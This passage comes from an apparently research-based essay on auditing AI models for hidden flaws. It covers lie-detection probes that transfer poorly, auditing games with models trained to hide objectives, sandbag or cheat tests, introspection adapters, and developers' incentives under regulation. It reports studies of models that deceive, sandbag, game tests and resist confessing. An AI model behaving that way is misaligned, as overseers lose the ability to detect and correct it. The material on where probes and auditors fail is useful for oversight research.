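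Deception looks more scattered. A few directions seem to capture each kind of lie very well, but they differ from one kind to the next. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained standard linear probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. The average AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, whereas probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93. On one set, where models falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the AUC was below 0.15, so the probe consistently rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Natarajan and colleagues saw the same contrast in their ten datasets, with probes trained and tested on the same dataset scoring at least 0.993 on nine of them.

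There is also evidence on the other side. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) were trained only on falsehoods about a model's context, yet they detected falsehoods about the model itself with an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that could reconcile these results, that some truth-related directions are general and others are specific to a domain. If so, the angles between directions predict how well a probe will transfer, and an auditor could check those angles before relying on the probe.

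Present evidence suggests that a short list of features is more likely to work for a narrow property, such as one kind of lie, than for "deception" or "safety" as a whole. An auditor who wants to cover ten kinds of lies may need ten short lists, which together come close to a broad evaluation.

### Choosing features for a reader with limited time

If a computer can read every feature but a person has time for only a few, the computer can choose which ones to show. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this arrangement in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. Their algorithm reads all the features of a case and shows the person at most k of them. It has the same objective as the person, who knows how common each combination of features is. An auditor with thousands of training records could use a similar tool, though the paper isn't about AI audits.

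The best features to show depend on how the reader interprets the selection. A *naive* reader learns only from the values shown. A *sophisticated* reader also knows the selection rule and considers why the algorithm chose those features. Suppose the algorithm can show only one of two yes-or-no test results. It could show the first if the two agree and the second if they differ. A sophisticated reader can then work out both results, while a naive reader learns only the one shown.

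Such codes can badly mislead a naive reader if the features differ in importance. In a version of Guo and Spiess's first example, one feature is 0 or 1, the other is 0 or 9, and the reader tries to estimate both. With such a code, a sophisticated reader makes no error. A naive reader has an average squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always shows the larger feature. But a rule designed for naive readers may give sophisticated readers much less information than they could use.

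Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the algorithm shows a single yes-or-no feature, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. For naive readers, the algorithm can try every allowed set, which is manageable if k is small. Under the model's assumptions, sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones with any given rule.

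For independent yes-or-no features, the best rule for naive readers is to show the biggest surprises. Suppose there are very many features, each present in 20% of cases, and the algorithm can show a tenth of them. A fixed list reduces the reader's squared error about the features by 10%. Showing features that are unexpectedly present reduces it by 40% for a naive reader. The reduction is 50% for a sophisticated reader, who can also infer that a feature the algorithm didn't show is more likely to be absent.

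When features are correlated, showing fewer can be better. Suppose a third of cases have only the first of two warning signs, a third have only the second, and a third have neither. A naive reader who learns that the first is absent raises the probability of the second from 1/3 to 1/2. In a case with neither sign, their total error is then larger than if they had seen nothing.

Guo and Spiess tried several rules on data about 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's price and its other characteristics. An error of 1 is what the reader would get without seeing any features.

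| What the reader sees | Error with one feature | Error with ten features |
|---|---|---|
| The same features for every home, chosen to complement each other | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| The biggest surprises for each home | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| The features that most reduce the error for each home | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Showing all 43 features gives an error of 0.24, which is worse than showing ten features chosen for each home. Guo and Spiess explain that unimportant features can add noise to the price estimate. But the rule can exclude harmful features only because it checks every choice against the home's actual price, which the reader never sees. If a home is more expensive than its features suggest, the rule can leave out features that would lower the estimate.

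In an audit, nobody knows the type in advance, so an algorithm couldn't use this rule. It could instead show the features with the most surprising values, but with ten features that did worse than a fixed list. The surprise rule ignores how important each feature is and how the features are related. A better rule might predict the type from all the features and then show the few that best convey that prediction. Until someone has tested such a rule, the housing data give an auditor more reason to start from a well-chosen fixed list than to select features with unusual values.

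## What experiments with auditors show

Blackwell's theorem assumes an evaluator who knows what every signal means. Real auditors have to learn this from a limited number of cases, so only experiments can show how much they gain from deeper access. In some experiments, researchers train a small program to act as the auditor and vary what it sees. In others, people or AI agents investigate a model in which researchers have hidden a flaw.

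### A grid of access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, which they call a *probe*, as the auditor. It receives information about a model and returns a verdict. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how many adjustable parameters it had, which is their measure of computing power. They trained a probe for every combination and checked its verdicts against the correct answers in three tasks.

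| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether the developer reported the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

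At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds a classifier's raw score before it becomes a yes or no (the *logit*) or, for a language model, a summary of the word probabilities in its reply. Further levels add hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer closest to the output.

Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times, using eight random starting points for each of eight versions of the data. They drew curves through the combinations that did equally well. If a curve links deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. The curves show the best of the 64 runs, so they slightly overstate the results. For Mistral with the reply text alone, for example, the best run of one probe scored 0.806 and the average run 0.777. However, a better kind of auditor might get more out of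 the same resources.

### Estimating a fairness gap

In the fairness task, deeper access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10.

This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. Someone who simply compares 50 yes-or-no predictions from each group can expect an error of up to about 0.08 from chance alone, and needs four times as many predictions to halve it. The hidden layers show how the classifier reached each prediction, but the main problem is having too few predictions.

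The probe also had help that few auditors get. Goyal and colleagues trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose fairness gaps they already knew.

### Detecting substituted responses

For the other two tasks, the measure of success is *AUROC*, which the previous section called AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For a yes-or-no test, AUROC is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case. Test A from the earlier sections therefore scores 0.9, and C and D both score 0.75. A higher AUROC doesn't make a test better for every decision, and even tests with equal scores can suit different users, since the regulator wants D and the company considering a recall wants C.

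In the substitution task, a dishonest developer receives a query but reports the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute that was as close as possible to the real query but for which the classifier made a different prediction with similar confidence.

With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. An auditor who sees only a "yes" can't tell whether it is the classifier's real answer without already knowing the classifier. Adding the logit raised the average score by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Each layer is computed from the one before it, so information about the input can only be lost, and the layer closest to the input has the most left. These averages include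 probes with a single query per classifier, which did little better than guessing at any level of access. Beyond about 100 queries, more data made little difference.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In another version, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite prediction, regardless of confidence. Such inputs lie close to the classifier's decision boundary and have logits near zero, so the logit alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

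### Detecting lies in language models

The lies come from *Liars' Bench* (2026), a collection of honest and dishonest replies compiled by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues. For training, Goyal and colleagues used questions such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. An instruction that the probe doesn't see tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The collection includes only statements that the model judges correctly when nobody asks it to lie. There are 5,000 to 5,400 replies for each model.

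Giving the probe the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of labelled transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only about 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a better result than 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer, but there were large differences between the models. The table shows the scores for the largest probe, which receives the word probabilities in every column.

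| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

Qwen accounts for most of the hidden layer's average advantage. For the other three models together, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers do slightly better, at 0.910 against 0.905. The amount of data needed to make up for less access may therefore differ from model to model.

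Mistral is also the only model for which deeper layers helped noticeably, but this may be because the probe received each layer compressed from several thousand numbers to 256. When Goyal and colleagues gave a simple logistic regression the complete layers, it scored 0.994 on Mistral with one layer and 0.997 with all six. In general, logistic regression did about as well as the best neural network. The small effect of computing power therefore applies to the size of this kind of probe, and doesn't show what an auditor could achieve by using more of it for automated investigations.

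The task probably exaggerates the value of looking inside the model. The probe receives the text as a compressed count of its words and has no knowledge of the world. An auditor who can look up whether Bishkek is a city could recognise nearly all of these lies from the text alone. The hidden layers may also reveal the instruction to deceive, because that instruction was in the model's context when Goyal and colleagues recorded its activations.

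The gain from white-box access depends on how good the black-box auditor is. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2026) measures success by this gain. Goyal and colleagues report that its white-box deception probes did only slightly better than black-box ones.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench:

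- **Wrong answers.** The user asks a dangerous multiple-choice question and states a harmful purpose, and the model picks a different letter from the one it normally would.
- **Denied knowledge.** The user again states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows.
- **False self-descriptions.** The model describes itself as, say, selfish, although it otherwise describes itself as supportive.

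With 3,000 transcripts and all layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. The table compares full access with the reply text alone, using results averaged over probe sizes. Liars' Bench doesn't include every kind of lie for every model.

| Kind of lie | Model | Reply text | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
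| Wrong answers | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Wrong answers | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Denied knowledge | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denied knowledge | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| Denied knowledge | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| False self-descriptions | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| False self-descriptions | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Full access beat the reply text alone in all eight cases. But on wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did best with the text and word probabilities but no hidden layers, scoring 0.570 and 0.558. Adding the hidden layers brought their scores back down to roughly the level of guessing.

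More training data also made the probes slightly worse on average. With all the layers, the average score on new kinds of lie was 0.695 with 100 transcripts, 0.701 with 300 and 0.668 with 3,000. The effect again varied widely. Averaged over the levels with hidden layers, the extra transcripts lowered the score for Mistral's wrong answers by 0.157 but raised the score for Gemma's self-descriptions by 0.072.

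Qwen's high score of 0.870 on denied knowledge falls to 0.624 when only the replies that deny knowledge are counted. Much of the original score apparently came from distinguishing "I don't know" from "yes", which anyone can do by reading the reply. The lower figure is rough because only 47 of these denials were honest.

Other studies also found that lie detectors transfer poorly, including the one by Moustafa and colleagues described in the previous section. Liars' Bench found that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

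### Why more information can make an evaluator worse

The more signals an evaluator has to learn to interpret from past cases, the easier it is to overfit to those cases. Suppose the type has a variance of 1 and depends linearly on many independent, normally distributed features. The ten best features explain 50% of the variance, and the best 60 explain 60%. If an evaluator estimates the weights of k features from n past cases by least squares, and the features leave a variance of v unexplained, the expected squared error on a new case is

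v × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1).

An evaluator with 100 past cases has an error of 0.56 if it sees ten features and 1.02 if it sees 60. The second result is slightly worse than always predicting the average, which gives an error of 1. The larger set is better only if there are more than 261 past cases.

Goyal and colleagues limited this problem by using held-out data to choose each probe's settings. Extra layers almost never hurt performance on the familiar kind of lie, but the probe still showed signs of memorisation. As they added layers, its loss on the training transcripts fell from 0.046 to 0.002, while its loss on new statements fell only from 0.204 to 0.183.

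A signal can also mean something different in new cases than it did in training. Suppose an evaluator can use the wording of a reply to judge correctly whether it is a lie 70% of the time, in both training and new cases. An internal signal is right 99% of the time in training because it detects an instruction to deceive. The new cases contain no such instruction, so an evaluator who learned to follow the signal is now right only 50% of the time, while one who never saw it is still right 70% of the time.

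Goyal and colleagues suggest something similar for the wrong answers. The summary of word probabilities has only eight numbers, which contain little information about any particular kind of lie, while a hidden layer gives the probe much more information specific to the lies in its training data. They consider this explanation plausible but didn't test it separately.

These results are consistent with Blackwell's theorem. An evaluator who knew how the internal signal behaves in the new cases would ignore it and lose nothing. But an auditor who has seen only one kind of lie has no way to know how the signal behaves in those cases.

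### The same information in another form

Language models acting as evaluators can also change their verdict without receiving any new information. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) recorded an AI agent answering 100 medical questions using PubMed, a database of research papers. The agent took 11 steps for each question. A language model then scored how strongly the record pointed to the correct answer before and after each step, so a higher score afterwards meant the step had helped.

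In one version of the experiment, the scorer saw only the record of the agent's work. In another, it also saw a short text that a language model had written from that record. The text adds no information about the correct answer, because its writer saw only what the scorer could also see. Zhang and Li point out that the two versions are equivalent in Blackwell's sense, so an ideal scorer would treat them alike.

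The real scorer's verdicts on whether a step had helped or harmed differed in 48.3% of comparisons between the versions, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. When Zhang and Li repeated the same version, the verdicts differed in only 0.3% of comparisons.

A follow-up experiment suggests why. Before the agent had retrieved any papers, 97 of the 100 added texts already contained a claim of support for at least one specific answer. These claims seem to have raised the score before the search, so finding real evidence appeared to lower it. Zhang and Li then told the writer to use only explicit evidence, and the unsupported claims disappeared. Among the 65 searches that found something, the average change in the log-odds of the correct answer rose from −1.9 to +3.9.

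All the questions come from one agent's work, and the follow-up used longer texts than the main experiment, so its explanation may not explain the original result. The findings are still a good reason for auditors to be careful with summaries, even if they can also read the source documents.

Extra material that contains new information also has mixed effects. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), AI auditors looked for mistakes in BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks for AI agents. Given summaries of how agents had carried out the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exactly identified more of the known mistakes than it did without them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified fewer. The comparison uses only 17 tasks that experts had revised, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Complete agent programs, which the auditors received for a different benchmark, were more useful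 than the summaries.

### The auditing game

Unlike a probe, which does only what it was trained to do, a human auditor can form a theory and follow it up. Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a program that scores replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

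Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies.

The game is only weak evidence that deeper access helps, because just four teams played. If access made no difference and one team failed at random, it would be the API team a quarter of the time. Auditors also differ in skill, and the same people can't replay the game with different access because they would already know the answer. The result therefore can't separate the effect of access from the effect of having better auditors.

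It also can't show whether the auditors succeeded because of the weights or the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives some evidence on this, because AI agents can play the same game many times from the same starting point. An agent with a chat interface, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42% without any change in access. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the results may not carry over to other models.

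The training data may reveal more in this game than in a real audit. Marks and colleagues taught the model its flaw partly through documents that describe it, so auditors who searched the data could find a description of it. If a developer causes a flaw by accident, the training data probably contains no such description.

Deep access does not guarantee success either. In another auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten detection methods, including some that examine activations or train the model further, failed to identify these models reliably.

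### Comparing tools with the same auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues controlled for the auditor's skill by giving the same AI agent different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the 13 conditions.

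| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with help | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with help | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with help | 58.0% |

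"With help" means a second model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the investigator. Without it, the same three techniques achieved 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat, so the help mattered more than permission to use the techniques.

Sheshadri and colleagues classify the three best tools as black-box because they don't use activations or weights. But an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. An auditor using these tools must negotiate for a more flexible interface, which is a much smaller request than access to the weights.

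White-box tools raised the average success rate on some targets and lowered it on others. On the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

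Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, because a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sometimes the agent doesn't use the tool at all. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the target continue plain text, it never used that tool.

A tool can also draw the agent away from better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering targets towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent had a budget of 25,000 tokens and used part of it on the wrong questions, whereas an ideal evaluator could have ignored the extra material.

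Finally, the agent may have the right evidence but not understand it. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a target that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

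A stronger investigator might make fewer of these mistakes. The targets are also unusual, because researchers deliberately taught each one a single behaviour through narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training leaves clear traces inside a model, so a flaw that arises gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find.

### Teaching a model to report its own flaws

Shenoy and colleagues later developed a white-box tool that deals more directly with the problem of not knowing what internal signals mean. It is an *introspection adapter*, a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe unusual behaviour it has learned. They built it as follows:

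1. They made about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks.
2. They trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked.
3. They trained the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. They attached it to other models with the same origin, including those in AuditBench.

The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The adapter's lead over black-box tools may be smaller than in this comparison, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best black-box tool.

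The adapter also worked in a case where an auditor who read the training data might have found nothing suspicious. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, on data that was either harmless or encrypted. Using the adapter and a program that summarised its reports, they identified the behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models.

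The result was less complete on a replica of the model from the auditing game. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them. This fits Anthropic's finding that the training data mattered in that game, but it could also be a weakness of the adapter, which had learned to report only one behaviour per model.

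The reports can be false, too. For two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of the replies contained a claim of some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the replies from comparable models that don't sandbag. If half of all models were sandbagging, a single claim would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 50% to only 68%. Such claims still provide some evidence, whereas the ten earlier methods had found nothing reliable.

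To use this method, an auditor needs the weights, the right to modify them and hundreds of models made from the same starting model, each with known behaviours. The method also works less well for flaws that the starting model already had. In a test with two behaviours, the model described them in 22% to 26% of its replies when they came from later training, but in only 8% to 10% when the starting model already had them.

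## When a developer wants an accurate evaluation

An auditor can modify a model's weights or read its training records only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. Some developers gain when an evaluator learns more and others lose, depending on the *payoff curve* φ(ŷ), which gives the developer's payoff for each evaluation ŷ. Suppose again that a model is either sound or flawed, so that the evaluation is the probability that it is sound.

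### Why curvature matters

Every developer would like a good verdict, but this doesn't tell us whether it wants an accurate one. Evaluators who draw the right conclusions have the same average verdict μ however much they see, and more evidence only spreads their verdicts out. For a curve of the form φ(ŷ) = a + bŷ + cŷ², the developer's average payoff is

E[φ(ŷ)] = φ(μ) + c × Var(ŷ).

The coefficient b affects only φ(μ), which is the same for every evaluator. If c is zero, the developer doesn't care how much the evaluator knows, even if it badly wants a high evaluation. If c is positive, the curve is convex and the developer gains from any increase in the variance of the evaluations; if c is negative, the curve is concave and the developer loses from any increase. The same holds for other convex and concave curves, with a mean-preserving spread in place of a higher variance.

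Iakovlev and Liang give an example of each. In the first, a risk-averse person receives a wage equal to the evaluation, so the payoff is concave. (They cite part (a) of their Theorem 2 here but mean part (b), which covers concave payoffs.) In the second, the person and the evaluator both lose the squared error. A model with evaluation ŷ is sound with probability ŷ, so the average loss is ŷ(1 − ŷ)² + (1 − ŷ)ŷ² = ŷ(1 − ŷ). The payoff is the negative of this, ŷ² − ŷ, which is convex.

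The table uses tests A and B from the earlier sections. Test A is right 90% of the time, and test B is right 70% of the time. Half of all models are sound, and √ŷ stands for the risk-averse payoff.

| What the evaluator sees | Average of √ŷ | Average of ŷ² − ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.707 | −0.25 |
| Test B | 0.692 | −0.21 |
| Test A | 0.632 | −0.09 |
| A perfect test | 0.500 | 0 |

A developer with a convex curve should therefore prefer whichever evaluator learns more, while a developer with a concave curve should prefer whichever learns less. The broad evaluator learns more under Iakovlev and Liang's assumptions, but the targeted evaluator may learn more if the useful information is in a few known features.

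### A developer that uses the result itself

Suppose a developer gains 1 by releasing a sound model, loses 4 by releasing a flawed one, and gets 0 by withholding it. Releasing a model with evaluation ŷ is worth ŷ − 4(1 − ŷ) = 5ŷ − 4 on average. The developer releases the model only if this is positive, so on average it gets the larger of 0 and 5ŷ − 4. As a function of ŷ, this is flat up to 0.8 and then rises with slope 5, so it is convex.

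The same is true of any decision. Each action's average payoff is a straight line in the probabilities, and the developer takes the action with the highest line. The maximum of several straight lines is convex. Conversely, according to *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), every convex function made of finitely many straight pieces gives the value of some decision problem.

If half of the developer's models are sound, it earns nothing without a test, because 0.5 is below 0.8. Test A raises its average payoff to 0.25, and a perfect test raises it to 0.5. Test B doesn't help, because even a model that passes has an evaluation of only 0.7, still below 0.8. So a test may not help a developer with its own decisions, but it never hurts if it is free and nobody else learns the result.

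### A developer that needs approval

Now suppose a regulator approves every model with an evaluation of at least 0.7, and the developer gains 1 from approval whether or not the model is sound. The payoff curve is then a step, which is neither convex nor concave.

If 80% of such models are sound, the regulator approves them all without a test, whereas a perfect test would cut approvals to 80%. But when the decision to release is the developer's own, a perfect test would raise the developer's average payoff from 0 to 0.8. The developer therefore has reason to test its models thoroughly and keep the results from the regulator.

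The table adds test C, which never flags a sound model, and test D, which never passes a flawed one. As before, C stands for a search of the weights and D for the training records.

| Test | Approved if 50% are sound | Approved if 80% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 62% |
| A | 50% | 74% |
| C (weights) | 0% | 90% |
| D (training records) | 25% | 40% |
| Perfect | 50% | 80% |

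When 80% of models are sound, the developer would prefer no test. If the law requires one, the developer prefers A to B and a perfect test to A, because a weak test flags many sound models. It could therefore reasonably oppose testing but ask for a more accurate test once testing is compulsory. It would also rather offer the weights than the training records. When only 50% of models are sound, it would rather offer the records, because a pass from C raises the estimated chance that the model is sound only to 2/3, which isn't enough for approval.

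### The developer's best test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows what a developer in this position would choose if it could design the test itself. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses how to investigate. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A perfect investigation leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even knowing how the investigation was designed, because half of the incriminated defendants are guilty.

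For the developer with 50% sound models and a bar of 0.7, the best test passes every sound model and as many flawed ones as it can while keeping the evaluation after a pass at or above the bar. If the test passes a share q of flawed models, the evaluation after a pass is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q), which equals 0.7 when q is 3/7. The regulator then approves 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 5/7 of all models, or about 71%, compared with 50% under a perfect test, and 30% of the approved models are flawed.

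Kamenica and Gentzkow also find this figure geometrically. Correct updating requires only that the evaluations average to the prior, and the developer can produce any distribution with that average by choosing the right test. It can therefore reach any point on a line between two points of its payoff curve. The line from an evaluation of 0 with payoff 0 to an evaluation of 0.7 with payoff 1 has a height of 5/7 at the prior of 0.5. In general, the best payoff is the height at the prior of the *concave closure*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff curve. The best test reveals nothing if the payoff curve is concave and everything if it is convex.

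This arrangement leaves the regulator no better off than it would be without a test. Suppose the regulator gains 3 by approving a sound model and loses 7 by approving a flawed one. It would then approve any model with at least a 0.7 chance of being sound, and at exactly 0.7, approval is worth 0 on average. The developer's test keeps every approved model at 0.7. The regulator could do better by committing to a bar of 0.9. The developer would then choose a test that passes only 1/9 of flawed models, and the regulator would gain 1.11 per model on average. A developer with 80% sound models would now want a test too, because it could no longer get approval without one. This commitment is hard to keep, because the regulator will be tempted to approve a model whose evaluation shows a 0.8 chance of being sound.

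Such a test is also risky for the developer. A pass puts the evaluation exactly at the threshold for approval, so any bad news from another source reverses the decision.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer commits to a test before it knows the result, then reports the result truthfully. They compare this to drug trials, where researchers have to register the design before they enrol anyone. They show that the outcome is the same if the developer can withhold results, as long as the regulator knows which test it ran and can verify what it reports. They also show that the developer can't gain more from any other form of communication than it gains from designing the test. An AI developer that runs many tests and then chooses among them doesn't meet the assumption, but this limit on its gain still applies if the regulator interprets the evidence correctly.

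Theorem 2 doesn't apply to approval thresholds, because it requires a smooth payoff curve that bends everywhere. When there are many covariates and the evaluator misses a good share of them, the evaluations lie close to the average. If that average is well below the threshold, neither the broad nor the targeted evaluator approves many models, and the developer has little reason to prefer either. If it is very close to the threshold, a favourable choice of covariates may be worth a lot to the developer, because even a tiny change in the evaluation can decide whether the model is approved.

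### How liability changes the value of testing

The developer that loses 4 by releasing a flawed model might earn a profit of 1 from the release and then pay 5 for the harm. If 80% of models are sound, a perfect test is worth 0.8 to it. If the law caps its liability at 2, releasing an untested model is worth 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, and the test adds only 0.2. With a cap of 1 or less, the test is worthless to the developer because it gains nothing by withholding a model it knows is flawed.

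Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study a firm that gradually pays for evidence about its product and decides when to stop and either launch or abandon it. The regulator can penalise the firm only if the product causes damage, and the penalty is capped. Without a penalty, the firm launches at once. If the cap is low enough relative to the firm's profit, even the highest penalty allowed produces too little testing. The regulator can get more testing by making the penalty smaller when the firm had stronger evidence before the launch. This requires no prior agreement with the firm, since the penalty depends only on the evidence.

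Liability has the opposite effect if it depends on what the developer knew. Suppose the developer pays 5 for the harm only if its own records had put the risk above 30%, and a court can obtain those records. If the evaluation is 0.7 or higher, the developer releases the model and keeps its profit of 1. If it is lower, the expected damages exceed the profit and the developer withholds the model. This is the same step as the approval threshold. With 80% sound models, the developer gets 1 without a test and 0.8 with a perfect one. A private test that was worth 0.8 to the developer under full liability now reduces its expected profit by 0.2, because a court can also see the result.

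An Illinois bill, SB 3444, came close to this rule. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the protection applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before the release. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass, and the law professor Anat Lior called its standard very low because recklessness or intent involving AI would be hard to prove. Proving either would be even harder if the developer had never run the test that could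 have shown the flaw.

Courts can penalise some deliberate ignorance. Poggi and Strulovici mention a California case in which the paint maker Sherwin-Williams had to pay hundreds of millions of dollars, essentially because it knew or should have known that lead paint was dangerous. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies can be said to know, argues that a firm's choice not to run an available test could count as evidence of wilful blindness. But the US Supreme Court has held that wilful blindness requires deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact that was highly probable. A developer that puts the risk of a flaw at 20% might not meet that standard, although a rule about what it should have known could still apply.

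### Fines, insurance and reputation

Fines can create any of these curves. Suppose 30% of models are flawed and a regulator bases each fine on the risk the evaluator reports. The table shows the average fine in millions of dollars.

| Rule for the fine | No test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × the risk | 3 | 3 |
| 10 × the risk squared | 0.9 | 3 |
| 10 × the risk, up to a maximum of 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
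| 3 if the risk is above 20% | 3 | 0.9 |
| 3 if the risk is above 50% | 0 | 0.9 |

When a fine depends on an outside evaluator's verdict, making it rise ever faster with the risk gives the developer a reason to keep the evaluator ignorant, even though it seems like a good way to deter dangerous models. A maximum fine gives the developer a reason to inform the evaluator, because worse findings can't raise the fine once it reaches the maximum. By contrast, a cap on damages for actual harm, as in the liability example, makes the developer's own testing less valuable.

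A fair insurance premium is proportional to the risk, so a developer that cares only about its average costs is indifferent to how much the insurer knows. A risk-averse developer would rather pay a moderate premium than take a test that could lead to either a low premium or a very high one. If the insurer refuses to cover models above a set level of risk, the developer faces a threshold again. If the insurance pays for all harm at a premium that doesn't depend on testing, the developer has no financial reason to test.

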